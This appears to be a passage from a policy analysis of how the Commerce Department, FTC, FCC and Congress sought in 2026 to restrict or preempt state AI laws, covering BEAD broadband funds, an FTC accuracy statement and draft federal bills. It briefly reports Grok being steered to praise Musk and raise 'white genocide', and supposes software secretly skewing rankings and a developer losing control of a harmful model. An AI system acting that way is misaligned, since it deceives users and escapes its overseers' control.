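The Commerce Department's list of onerous state AI laws and its notice on broadband money were both due by 11 March 2026. Neither had become public by early December, and no state appears to have lost broadband money over an AI law. But the department had also not told any state how it could spend most of the roughly $21 billion, so even states with hardly any AI laws were waiting.

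### How BEAD works

Congress created BEAD in the 2021 infrastructure law to bring broadband to homes and businesses without adequate internet service. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency headed by Assistant Secretary Arielle Roth, runs the program. Under the U.S. Code's *Grants for broadband deployment*, every state gets at least $100 million. NTIA distributes most of the rest according to each state's share of the country's "unserved" locations, which can't get a reliable connection of 25 megabits per second for downloads and 3 for uploads. Another tenth of the budget goes to states with unserved locations in areas where building is expensive. The formula therefore favors rural states.

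States receive the money in stages. Once NTIA approves a state's initial proposal, the state can draw at least 20 percent of its allocation. It then holds a competition among internet providers and submits a final proposal. If NTIA approves that too, the statute requires the agency to make the rest available.

Besides new networks, the statute lets states spend the broadband money on mapping, Wi-Fi in apartment buildings, and programs that help people get online, including affordable devices. It also allows "any use determined necessary by the Assistant Secretary". Under the Biden administration's rules, states had planned to use leftover money for training workers, telehealth, cybersecurity and digital literacy, according to StateScoop's *NTIA shares long-awaited update on use of leftover BEAD funds*.

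The Trump administration rewrote those rules in June 2025. NTIA's *BEAD Restructuring Policy Notice* (2025) promised taxpayers the "Benefit of the Bargain" and set new requirements for approving states' final proposals. States had to hold another round of bidding that emphasized the lowest cost and dropped the earlier preference for fiber-optic cable, which helped cheaper technologies such as satellite. The notice also withdrew approval of all non-deployment activities NTIA had already accepted (quoted in Office of Rep. McClain Delaney, 2025).

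By September 2026 NTIA expected to spend about $18.2 billion connecting about 3.79 million locations, and it still estimated that $21 billion would be left over. Together the two figures fall short of $42.45 billion, partly because the statute sets aside some money for administration and partly because the totals keep changing.

Roth describes the $21 billion as savings. That is fair for the cost of construction, though Democrats object that the cheaper connections are less reliable. It is misleading if it implies that the Treasury can keep the money, because when a state doesn't use its full allocation by the deadline, NTIA must give the unused part to other states with approved proposals.

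### A year of postponements

In early December 2025, Roth said NTIA was assuming states would get to use their savings. Broadband Breakfast's *164 State Lawmakers Urge Release of Billions in Obligated BEAD Funds* (2025) reported that legislators from 28 states asked for the money on 9 December, two days before Trump signed his order.

The following week, 14 senators urged NTIA to preserve the states' access to the funds. Six were Republicans, from Nebraska, Kansas, Idaho and Alaska. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Senators Want to Keep Non-Deployment Funds* (2025), Republicans in Congress had not signed earlier letters to NTIA on the subject.

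Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a Senate subcommittee on 10 February 2026 that returning the money to the Treasury "is not the plan" and that he would follow the statute exactly. On 6 March, five days before the deadline, Roth announced that the guidance would be late. She wanted more time to review comments and to hear from state broadband officials at a meeting in Washington, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026).

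Lutnick gave senators a new timeline on 22 April, saying that his department hoped to finish "over the next two months". Four House Democrats cited that testimony in a letter of 11 June (Office of Rep. McClain Delaney, 2026) and asked for the guidance by 22 June, but it did not appear.

At a House hearing on 30 June, Roth promised guidance "this summer". When Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, asked about the AI condition, Roth said there was "no final decision" and that she would not prejudge the review, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). Matsui said her state should not have to choose between its AI laws and money for rural communities.

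NTIA finally published a notice on 3 September, but it covers only additional construction. States may use some of the leftover money for a "true-up" round to reach unserved locations that earlier bidding missed. Some were missed because the federal coverage maps were wrong, and others because a provider in another subsidy program had defaulted. Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026) noted that the promised guidance would still have to specify which states' AI laws made them ineligible.

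An NTIA spokesperson said the next day that the September notice was the guidance Roth had promised for the summer. Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) reports that other uses would have to wait until the agency had "a better sense" of what the new round would cost. For that round, states and NTIA have up to 97 days to settle which locations qualify, then 90 days for bidding and another 90 for NTIA's review. If every step takes its full time, the last approvals will come around June 2027.

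On 30 September, Jeanne Shaheen, a New Hampshire Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, led another letter asking Lutnick and Roth to release the guidance. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) lists four more signatories, including Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican.

NTIA could have published the AI condition separately, since it doesn't need to know the cost of a bidding round to decide whether a state law is onerous. Politics may partly explain the delay. An even-handed list would probably include some laws from Republican states, such as Utah's chatbot disclosure rule, and omitting them while naming similar laws elsewhere would be easy to attack as partisan. The order's only example, Colorado's 2024 law, also no longer exists.

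### What Wisconsin could lose

Wisconsin's allocation was $1.05 billion. In a letter of 24 April published by the Wisconsin Office of the Governor (2026), Governor Tony Evers and Senator Tammy Baldwin, both Democrats, wrote that the state was still waiting for NTIA's guidance on more than $300 million of it. They had expected the guidance by 11 March because of the deadline in Trump's order.

One of Wisconsin's AI laws requires political ads to disclose AI-generated audio or video. The order doesn't mention Wisconsin, but if Commerce decided that this rule compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment and put it on the list, the state could lose the $300 million, more than a quarter of its allocation, while keeping roughly $750 million for the networks already in its plan.

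The loss could still affect those networks. Evers and Baldwin wanted quick access to the leftover money mainly because some companies will probably withdraw or fail to finish, and the state would need to pay someone else to serve those homes. They also wanted to use it to train technicians and construction crews, speed up permits, and teach people the skills they need in "an AI-enabled economy", so the loss could also cut AI training.

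The September notice probably reduces the amount at risk. Wisconsin could argue that money for a new round of construction no longer counts as non-deployment funds and is therefore safe. Researchers at New York Law School estimated that reaching up to a million extra locations nationwide would cost between $5.6 billion and $9.3 billion. Broadband Breakfast's *About 1 Million BEAD-Eligible Locations Remain, Researchers Say* includes another calculation, that NTIA could make about $5.3 billion available. Those figures would leave roughly $12 billion to $16 billion for other uses. NTIA tentatively counted only 477,000 locations, which would leave more.

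### Does the broadband statute allow it?

The statute gives NTIA no express power to disqualify a state because of its AI laws. It lets the agency take back a grant if the state breaks the program's rules on choosing and supervising contractors, performs badly, or wastes money. Once NTIA has approved a state's complete final proposal, the agency "shall make available" the rest of the state's allocation. NTIA had approved every state's proposal by the end of August, though Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) reported that the proposals from California and Illinois still needed approval from another Commerce agency.

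NTIA could answer that it has never approved any non-deployment spending, because its 2025 notice told states to describe only their construction projects in their final proposals. The statute lets NTIA approve a proposed use of money only if it is in the public interest and serves the law's purposes. Roth might claim that extra broadband spending in a state hostile to AI fails that test.

The argument is weak because the test applies to how the state would use the money. Buying laptops for poor families in Milwaukee serves the public interest just as much whether or not Wisconsin regulates political ads. Roth has more discretion over the open-ended category of uses that she considers necessary, but Congress listed several other uses. House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2026) argued in March that NTIA can't forbid those listed uses, and that withholding the money would be an impoundment,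 a refusal by the executive branch to spend what Congress has appropriated. A 1974 law restricts impoundments.

McClain Delaney and her colleagues went further and called the delay itself unlawful, arguing that the statute requires NTIA to approve a single final proposal covering both construction and other uses. The provision they cite limits each state to one final proposal but doesn't specify what that proposal must cover, so it supports their argument less than they suggest. The duty to release the remainder is a better basis for their complaint.

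Even a state with a good argument could have trouble winning. Only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., may review NTIA's decisions under the BEAD statute, and it must uphold them unless it finds corruption, bias or misconduct. The wording resembles the test for overturning a private arbitrator's award, which losing parties rarely meet. Congress also exempted these decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that states normally use to challenge federal agencies. A state would argue that defying the statute falls under one of the grounds for review, "any other misbehavior" that harms a party's rights. It would probably add constitutional claims, since courts are reluctant to assume that Congress meant to block them.

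### Limits on conditions

The Constitution lets Congress attach conditions to federal money, even on subjects it could not regulate directly. But here the condition comes from the president. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit ruled that Trump could not withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officers, because Congress had not authorized him to. In 2020 the Second Circuit allowed immigration conditions on a police grant, but only after finding authority for them in the grant statute. The administration would need to find similar authority in the BEAD law.

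If it did, the condition would also have to be clear. In *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981), residents of a Pennsylvania institution for people with intellectual disabilities argued that the state had taken on a duty to treat them better when it accepted federal money. The Supreme Court disagreed because Congress had not made that duty an unambiguous condition of the grant. The Court compared such grants to contracts, which a state must accept knowingly.

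States joined BEAD under a statute that doesn't mention AI. They could not have known in 2021 that a law on hiring software might cost them broadband money, and they still can't tell which laws Commerce considers onerous. NTIA could reply that a published list would give each state clear notice before it accepted the remaining funds. That would address the notice problem for future spending, but an agency can't use a list to add a condition that Congress left out.

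A condition must also relate to the purpose of the money. *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) concerned a federal law that withheld 5 percent of certain highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. The Court upheld the law because Congress wanted safe roads, and young people were driving across state lines to drink where it was legal.

For BEAD, the administration argues that AI and broadband depend on each other, since new AI applications need fast networks. Roth told the House hearing that the two have a "symbiotic relationship". The administration may mean that useful AI services give rural households a reason to pay for a fast connection, so laws that discourage those services would leave broadband companies with fewer customers and less money to maintain their networks.

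That is plausible for a law that drove popular AI services out of a state, but much less so for most of the laws the administration dislikes. A household won't cancel its internet subscription because a bank has to explain how its software assesses loans. If NTIA could set conditions on any law that regulates a business using the internet, it could also set them on a state's gambling, privacy and sales-tax laws. Sean Conway, a former NTIA general counsel, said the most interesting question would be how the notice justified the condition's relevance to BEAD.

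The Supreme Court has never struck down a spending condition for being unrelated to its program, so states can't be certain of winning on this point. But lower courts have been stricter. In June 2025 a federal judge in Rhode Island stopped the Transportation Department from making states help enforce immigration law in exchange for transportation money, partly because he saw no connection between the two.

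The states would have more trouble proving coercion. The law in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) threatened to take away all of a state's existing Medicaid money if it refused to expand the program. That money made up over 10 percent of an average state's budget, and Chief Justice John Roberts called the threat "a gun to the head". In *Dole*, by contrast, South Dakota had risked less than half of one percent of its budget. Wisconsin's two-year budget is about $111 billion, so a one-time loss of $300 million would be about 0.3 percent of it. A court would most likely find that a state could resist that pressure.

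California has already faced a similar choice over broadband rules. In November 2026 it accepted $1.4 billion for construction while disputing conditions that consumer advocates feared would nullify its net neutrality law, according to *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026). A state on the AI list might also take the money and fight the condition afterward.

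### Other federal grants

The order's review of other discretionary grants has had few public results, and no grant with a condition on state AI laws had come to light by early December 2026. Agencies run so many grant programs that an agency could have added such a condition without attracting much attention.

A separate change might make these conditions easier to impose. On 29 May 2026 the White House budget office and 41 other agencies proposed to rewrite the general rules for managing federal grants (Congressional Research Service, *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants*, 2026). The California Attorney General's Office (2026) objected in July that recipients would have to follow "undefined political priorities" and that the rules would limit funding related to diversity programs, gender and immigration. The proposal covers grants generally, but an agency that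 can enforce vague priorities would have less need for a specific rule about AI.

Conditions on other grants would face the same legal limits as those on BEAD money, and some would be even harder to connect to the grant's purpose. Suppose a state applied for a competitive grant to repair a bridge, and the Transportation Department demanded a promise not to enforce a law on AI in hiring. The department would have to explain how the hiring law relates to the bridge repair. A similar condition would be easier to defend on a grant to test AI in schools if the state law restricted such testing.

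State law could also hinder the non-enforcement agreements the order calls for. A governor may have no power to suspend a statute, and in many states an independently elected attorney general decides whether to enforce it. The legislature might have to approve the agreement, in which case applying for a grant would require another vote on the AI law.

### How a missing list can still deter

Bullock thought the funding provisions were the part of the order most likely to affect state legislation, because legislators could abandon a bill for fear of losing money even if the law would be valid. Some legislators did cite the threat to their broadband funds.

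An unpublished list can deter more bills than a published one. If Commerce listed only five laws, legislators elsewhere could see what it objected to and write their own bills differently. Without a list, almost any AI bill carries some risk. If a state has $300 million in broadband money at stake and a legislator sees a one-in-ten chance that a bill would forfeit it, the expected loss is $30 million, while postponing the bill for a year may do little harm. A state also can't easily challenge the list in court before Commerce publishes it, since there is no decision for a judge to review.

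But the threat weakens over time. Legislators who saw the department miss its deadline and then its own target dates have good reason to think the risk is smaller. The new round of construction will also use up some of the money.

The threat is greatest for states that need the money most. Bullock quotes Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who argued during the debate over the moratorium that small conservative states with many rural residents need BEAD funds, while California and New York can afford to give them up and keep their technology laws. Republican legislators also have more reason to avoid a quarrel with Trump.

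The delay is hurting those states as well. Republican senator Deb Fischer of Nebraska wants to spend leftover money on internet connections for precision agriculture, in which farmers use sensors and data to manage their fields. In March she, Collins and Jerry Moran of Kansas asked NTIA for another round of construction, and in September she thanked the agency for agreeing. But the farming projects still need NTIA's permission, and staying off the list doesn't help Nebraska get it sooner.

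It is unclear how much of the delay is due to the AI condition. NTIA has attributed the delay to the volume of comments and the unknown cost of the new round. It had also withdrawn approval for non-deployment spending six months before Trump signed the order.

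## The FTC and FCC routes to preemption

On 1 July 2026, almost four months late, the FTC issued a proposed version of the document that Trump's order asked for. The agency proposed to treat some hidden changes to AI output as deception, even if a company makes them to comply with a state law, and argued that federal law may override such a state law. The FCC does not yet have to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models, because the order ties that task to the Commerce Department's list, which is still missing.

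The commissioners approved the proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) by two votes to none, according to the FTC (2026). The Federal Register published it on 7 July, and the public had until the end of the month to comment. The register still listed it as a proposal on 31 August, and it is unclear whether the commission has adopted a final version since. Adoption would change little in law, because a policy statement sets out which cases the agency intends to bring but doesn't bind companies, and a court hearing such a case would interpret the FTC Act for itself.

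### How obeying a state law could become deception

Since 1983 the FTC has used a three-part test for deception under Section 5. A company's statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people, those people are acting reasonably, and it is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The company's motive doesn't matter. The FTC has already used this test against AI companies, including DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer".

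| Part of the test | The FTC's argument | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Something likely to mislead | Companies have led people to believe that their systems aim for the best possible output, then secretly steer them toward another goal | Much of the evidence is advertising slogans |
| Reasonable consumers | People use AI to get accurate answers and have no reason to expect hidden ideological aims | The FTC has no survey of what people expect |
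| Materiality | People rely on the answers, and may pay for a product that is worse by design | The FTC presumes this for the whole industry |

The FTC argues that because motive is irrelevant, a company that secretly steers its model can't defend itself by pointing to a state law that pushed it to do so. If a state law requires a company to deceive its customers, the agency argues, that law "obviously conflicts" with Section 5 and is preempted.

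Colorado is the main example. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the FTC objects to both the state's 2024 law and its replacement, SB 26-189. The new law may make a developer liable when a customer uses the developer's system to discriminate, so the FTC worries that developers will quietly adjust their models to avoid lawsuits.

That is very different from a law requiring deception. In a joint comment, the advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) point out that SB 26-189 divides fault in cases under existing discrimination law. It also limits a developer's liability to uses that the developer intended, documented, advertised or otherwise took part in. A company that sells software for sorting résumés would probably not be liable if a landlord used it to choose tenants.

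The FTC's press release also makes the proposal look stronger than it is. It names Colorado's law and says that federal law implicitly overrides such a law wherever the two conflict. Nobody disputes that general rule; the question is whether Colorado's law conflicts with Section 5.

### What the companies promised

*Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) is the most thorough critique of the deception theory. Sayyed, who ran the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, agrees with part of the proposal. He thinks the FTC should be able to act if a company hides that its product serves a very different goal from the one it advertises.

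He objects that the agency has assumed what it needs to prove. It quotes slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket". The FTC has long treated such boasts as puffery, which reasonable people don't take literally. When an ad's implied meaning isn't obvious, the agency must show how consumers understand it, for example with a survey. Here it has drawn a single promise from the marketing of several companies, though the joint commenters note that xAI sells Grok as "truth-seeking" and "unfiltered" while Anthropic describes Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure".

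The FTC also relies on a figure that, more than 90 percent of the time, people accept AI answers without checking them. This shows that people trust the answers, but not what they think the developer trained the model to do. Someone who never checks an answer may still assume that the company balances accuracy against safety and the law. The FTC itself accepts that AI systems pursue several goals at once and that users often expect this.

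*Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, makes the opposite assumption, that a reasonable consumer expects companies to obey the law, including state laws against biased software. It cites a poll in which 75 percent of people wanted companies to prove that the AI they use for jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate. But the poll measured what people want the law to require, which may differ from what they believe companies already do. EPIC's assumption seems more natural than the FTC's, but there is little evidence for either.

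The FTC also has not shown that companies are secretly distorting facts. According to Sayyed, its main evidence is one Fox News article about remarks by an Anthropic employee. He suggests that the commission use its power to demand information from companies before adopting a policy.

### What the proposal exempts

The FTC would not treat ordinary AI errors, or "hallucinations", as deception in themselves, because they come from the limits of the technology. A company could still be liable for lying about how often they happen. In a letter published by the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), 21 attorneys general argue that this exemption is too broad, because errors may increasingly result from design choices as the technology improves. For example, a company makes such a choice if it could halve its error rate but prefers a cheaper model.

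The proposal also exempts companies' cybersecurity limits and their refusals to produce content that the First Amendment doesn't protect, such as child sexual abuse material. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* notes that users may also ask for inaccurate output, for instance in fiction.

Sayyed finds these exemptions sensible but hard to derive from the FTC's theory. A user who asks for working malware to test her own network and gets a refusal has not received what she asked for. He argues that if hidden steering is deceptive, it should be deceptive whatever its purpose, unless consumers expect one kind and not another. Consumers may well have such expectations, since many people know that chatbots refuse some requests, but the FTC has presented no evidence that they do.

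A company can avoid liability by disclosing its aims. The FTC wants the disclosure to be prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect, so a line in the terms of service would not qualify. Arnold & Porter asks whether a company could state that it designs its outputs to comply with the law, including bans on discrimination. The proposal leaves this unclear, although it is probably the answer that companies trying to obey a state law need most.

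### Two rankings of job applicants

Suppose a call center buys software to rank applicants by how likely they are to meet their targets in the first year. The vendor trained it on the résumés of workers whom managers had hired and promoted. Ben, who is 30, scores 66 percent. Anna, who is 55, scores 60 percent, and Ben gets the last interview.

The vendor then tests the software for bias by comparing past scores with workers' actual results. Younger workers did about as well as predicted, but among older workers with scores near 60 percent, 75 percent met their targets. The software had learned to mark down people who graduated long ago, because managers rarely promoted them. The vendor removes the graduation date and retrains it on workers' results. Anna now scores 74 percent and Ben still scores 66 percent, so she gets the interview.

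The adjusted ranking is more truthful because it better predicts what the employer wanted to know. The raw ranking instead reflected whom the managers had favored. In this case, removing the bias brings the product closer to what the vendor advertised, and leaving it in could itself mislead customers.

The attorneys general make this argument, and the FTC's own record supports it. In 2023 the agency accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of failing to test the accuracy of its facial recognition system, and found that the system had especially harmed Black, Asian, Latino and women customers. Beaudet, writing for the Digital Chamber, an industry group, says its members have to tune facial recognition to work equally well on Black and white faces.

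The answer changes if the original scores were correct. Suppose the test shows that those scores predicted results equally well for both age groups, but few older applicants reached the shortlist. Fearing a lawsuit, the vendor secretly adds ten points to the score of everyone over 40. Anna rises from 60 to 70 and overtakes Ben, although he remains more likely to meet his targets. If the vendor still advertises a ranking by expected performance, it has deceived the employer.

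The FTC has a good case against that vendor. The attorneys general therefore go too far in claiming that the changes companies make to comply with discrimination law never reduce accuracy. Some could, depending on what the company changed and what the software was meant to predict.

But the FTC could win that case without affecting any state law, because the deception is in the advertisement. Colorado doesn't require vendors to add points for age, and federal law has banned adjusting job-test scores for race or sex since 1991.

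For many uses of a chatbot, there is no result to check an answer against. Sayyed cites marriage advice and persuasive essays, where many different answers could be good. The joint commenters add that a language model is not much use until its developer has trained it to hold a conversation, follow instructions and prefer some answers to others, so there is no neutral original that the FTC could tell a company to return to. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) makes the same point in its title. A chatbot can still get facts wrong, and the FTC's theory would fit well if a company secretly trained one to give a false date for a battle.

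### Can a company obey both laws?

The vendor in the second version could tell the call center that it adds points for older applicants. The call center would then know what it was buying, so the vendor would not be deceiving it, though the practice might break other laws. Sayyed argues that this defeats the FTC's preemption claim. Section 5 forbids a mismatch between what a company tells people and what it does, so a company can follow a valid state law and still comply with Section 5 by describing its product honestly. The FTC's own proposal allows for such disclosure.

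Arnold & Porter notes that the disclosure may also have to reach the people a company uses the system on. The vendor or the employer might have to inform Anna and Ben. That could be a nuisance, but from January 2027 SB 26-189 will require companies that use such software for an important decision to tell people anyway.

Only an unusual state law, such as one that made vendors adjust their rankings and forbade them to tell customers, would make it impossible for a vendor to obey both state and federal law. The joint commenters say the FTC has identified no state law that requires deception. Many of the laws the administration dislikes require companies to disclose more.

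The FTC could fall back on the argument that state laws obstruct the purpose of Section 5 even when companies can comply with both. Arnold & Porter suggest that a state might pressure developers to alter their outputs in ways that are hard to explain to users, which makes hidden distortion more likely. This is the best version of the theory, but the same reasoning would override too many state laws. A state ban on lead in paint gives manufacturers a reason to lie about their ingredients, and nobody thinks the federal ban on deception therefore overrides the lead ban.

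The only case the FTC cites on preemption gives its position little support. In *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline Co.* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a Michigan law that required interstate gas pipeline companies to get the state's approval before issuing long-term securities. Congress had put a federal agency in charge of wholesale gas rates and pipeline facilities, and had given it tools to examine the companies' financing. Section 5 gives the FTC no comparable control over the design of AI.

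States have also had their own consumer-protection laws alongside Section 5 for decades. TechFreedom (2026), a technology think tank, pointed this out to the FTC in March, the day before the order's deadline, and argued that nothing in the text of Section 5 preempts state law.

The FTC has a stronger argument when it denies that obeying state law is a defense. Sayyed cites a 1976 decision that let the agency act against the retailer Spiegel even if Spiegel's conduct was proper under Illinois law. In 1985 a federal appeals court upheld an FTC rule that stopped lenders from using some remedies that states allowed. But a lender could give up a remedy without breaking any state law, whereas a developer that ignores Colorado's requirements may face a penalty. The 1985 case also involved a formal rule. To write one for AI, the FTC would have to give advance notice, hold hearings and defend the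 rule in court.

Sayyed thinks a formal rule is the lawful route if the FTC wants to impose binding duties. The joint commenters doubt that even a formal rule could override state AI laws, because Congress has never clearly given the FTC power to set standards for what AI systems produce. They are probably right about a rule that tried to define accurate output. A narrower rule against false claims about how a company designed its model would be much easier to defend, but it would leave nearly all state AI laws in place.

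### Free speech and pressure on developers

The joint commenters first object on constitutional grounds. They imagine a federal agency telling newspapers that they have promised readers the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer. They think courts would immediately reject this, and that AI developers deserve similar protection when deciding how their models should answer.

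In 2024 the Supreme Court held that social media platforms engage in protected expression when they choose which posts to display. The Court has not decided whether training a chatbot is the same kind of choice, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised AI as an open question. The FTC would probably reply, as the law firm Arnold & Porter expects, that it is pursuing misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment doesn't protect.

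The strength of that reply depends on what the FTC demands. Ordering a company to withdraw a false claim about its product raises few constitutional problems. Making it announce that it puts ideology ahead of accuracy raises more, because the company may sincerely disagree. The joint commenters would rather have developers disclose existing facts, such as the standing instructions they give a chatbot. That would serve the FTC's stated purpose without anyone having to decide which answers are ideological.

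The proposal's examples also make it vulnerable, because they concern "equity", correcting "historical injustices" and left-wing ideology. Sayyed warns that a court could infer that the government is favoring one political side. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to the FTC becoming an "arbiter of truth". The joint commenters point out that a later administration could use the same theory against a chatbot's answers on climate change or vaccines.

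They also worry that the FTC can influence companies without winning any case. An investigation is expensive, and a developer may change its model to avoid one. They compare the treatment of xAI and Anthropic. Updates to xAI's Grok led it to praise Elon Musk extravagantly and to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, yet they say that the FTC never investigated. Trump, meanwhile, called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered agencies to stop using its products. Much of Anthropic's treatment concerns government purchasing, not FTC enforcement. But Grok is a fair test of FTC enforcement because those updates look like the kind of steering the proposal describes.

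EPIC sees the FTC's statement as putting pressure on state law. A developer that adjusts its software to comply with a state's rules risks an FTC investigation, while one that doesn't risks a penalty from the state. A company could reduce both risks through disclosure, but the vague standard makes it hard to know how much is enough. EPIC wants the FTC to withdraw the statement.

Supporters of the proposal were often more interested in issues other than preempting state AI laws. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank, calls the proposal "an important step" in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026). But the group mainly wants companies to disclose when their answers rely heavily on the state media of countries such as China and Russia, and it does not discuss state AI laws.

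Industry groups that want preemption did not expect to get it from the FTC, and the companies that would benefit most from the preemption theory seem unwilling to rely on it. NetChoice (2026) wrote that guidance "cannot substitute for true legal preemption" and asked the agency to advise Congress on a national law. It also wanted protection for companies that comply with state law in good faith, which is nearly the opposite of what the FTC proposed. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) also wants to end the patchwork of state laws and looks to Congress to do it.

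A narrower group of state officials objected than in 2025. Ohio, Tennessee, Arkansas and Utah, whose Republican attorneys general had opposed the moratorium, did not sign the letter to the FTC. They may have seen less danger in a nonbinding document.

### The FCC's disclosure standard

Trump's order gives the FCC a more practical goal. If the commission adopted a federal reporting standard, a developer could describe its models and their risks once, and states could not demand conflicting reports. This would address the easiest part of the complaint about patchwork state laws to fix, since few people benefit when a company files several versions of the same report.

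Tying the FCC's deadline to the Commerce list makes some sense, because the list would show which state disclosure rules the administration wants to displace. But the order does not stop the FCC from acting sooner, and the commission could ask developers what they already have to report without the list.

The FCC had already taken an interest in state AI laws before Trump signed the order, in a proceeding on barriers to building wireline networks. Several state attorneys general filed comments on 17 December 2025, and EPIC and two other groups filed theirs the next day. EPIC described the proceeding as an attempt to preempt state AI policy. The order calls for a different proceeding, on a reporting standard for AI models. When EPIC criticized the FCC in July 2026, it still cited only the older proceeding, which is weak evidence that the commission had not opened a new one by then.

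The larger problem is the FCC's legal authority. The Communications Act lets the FCC preempt state rules that prohibit a company from offering telecommunications service, or have that effect. If a state made it almost impossible for a phone company to use AI to route calls, the FCC could plausibly step in. It would be much harder to argue that a state prevents anyone from offering phone service by requiring a safety report from OpenAI. The provision is also for removing state rules, whereas the order is meant to get the FCC to write a federal one.

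The commission could instead classify chatbots as "information services", which the act defines as offering a capability for generating, processing or retrieving information over telecommunications. Chatbots fit that definition surprisingly well, but the classification would give the FCC little power over state laws. In *Mozilla*, the court rejected the FCC's attempt to stop states from regulating broadband, which it had also classified as an information service.

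In 2005 the FCC adopted a policy statement with principles for an open internet, and in 2008 it tried to enforce them through an order against Comcast for interfering with file sharing. A federal appeals court threw out the order in 2010 because the commission had not tied it to any responsibility that Congress had given it. The joint commenters cite the case against the FTC's statement, but it is at least as much of a problem for an FCC standard on AI.

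The best precedent for the FCC is *Mozilla*. Although the court struck down the ban on state rules, it upheld a requirement that broadband providers disclose how they manage their networks. The FCC had based that requirement on a provision about barriers facing small businesses in telecommunications and information services. It could try to claim authority over AI under the same provision, arguing that start-ups need clear information about the models they build on.

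Broadband providers run the networks that Congress created the FCC to oversee, while most AI developers only use them. If the FCC could regulate any company that sends a product over the internet, it could also write disclosure rules for banks and newspapers. A developer that stopped filing a state's reports because of an FCC standard would be betting that a court would accept such broad authority.

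## Federal bills to replace state AI laws

In 2026 members of both parties drafted federal bills to override state AI laws, but none had become law by early December. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the main proposals would also impose federal safety duties on AI developers, so much of the debate is now about how strict those duties should be and how much state law they should replace.

### The White House framework

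On 20 March 2026, the White House responded to section 8 of Trump's order with the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a list of recommendations to Congress. It covers seven subjects, from child safety to job training, and leaves Congress to draft a bill. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, an analysis by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that the recommendations are not binding.

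The framework asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". It would also stop states from:

- regulating how companies develop AI;
- unduly burdening the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it;
- penalizing developers when other people break the law with their models.

The first item would end the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. The second could override rules on hiring software, because employers can legally sort résumés by hand without telling applicants how. The third could threaten laws like Minnesota's ban on "nudification", which makes the supplier of a tool liable for what its users create.

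The framework's list of state laws to spare differs from the one in Trump's order. Section 8 of the order exempted "child safety protections" without qualification. The framework protects "generally applicable" child-safety laws, such as bans on child sexual abuse material, including AI-generated material. A law on what chatbot companies must do when a teenager mentions suicide applies only to AI, so it might not qualify. Another passage would let states enforce "particular laws to protect children", which may be broader. A bill would have to settle which laws are covered.

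The exemption for state laws on data centers also narrowed. The order had exempted state laws on AI infrastructure, apart from broad permitting reforms, while the framework mentions only zoning laws that determine where data centers go. Both documents exempt a state's rules on its own use of AI. The framework adds general anti-fraud and consumer protection laws, which the order had not listed.

In return, Congress would require AI services that minors are likely to use to check ages, for instance by asking a parent, and to reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. Companies that build the most capable models would face much lighter demands under the framework. National security agencies would be expected to understand those models and consult their developers, but Congress would not create a new federal body to write AI rules. States would lose their frontier laws without a federal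 equivalent, which was the main objection to the moratorium.

The free-market R Street Institute welcomed the framework in *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*. It argued that the states with the most onerous rules, mainly California and New York, would otherwise set the standard for everyone.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium, released her own draft bill two days before the White House released its framework. Her TRUMP AMERICA AI Act shares most of the framework's priorities, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, but differs on copyright and developers' liability. It would repeal Section 230, the law that shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. The draft is consistent with her insistence in 2025 that Congress pass federal protections first.

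### Floors and ceilings

A federal AI law could set a floor or a ceiling for state laws. States may exceed a floor, such as the federal minimum wage, but a ceiling stops them from requiring more than federal law does.

A House draft released in June 2026 would give developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the federal government, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois allow only 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the draft with state laws.

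Suppose a developer learns on a Monday morning that it lost control of a model, which injured someone before the company shut it down. Because the danger is over, the 15-day federal deadline applies. The company must still tell New York by Thursday morning, unless federal law bars states from setting stricter incident-reporting rules, in which case it can wait two weeks.

A federal floor does little for a company that complains about a patchwork of state laws, since the company would have to file a federal report in addition to the state ones. A federal ceiling gives the company a single deadline, but everyone then depends on Congress to choose the right one and to change it if 15 days proves too long.

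### The June draft

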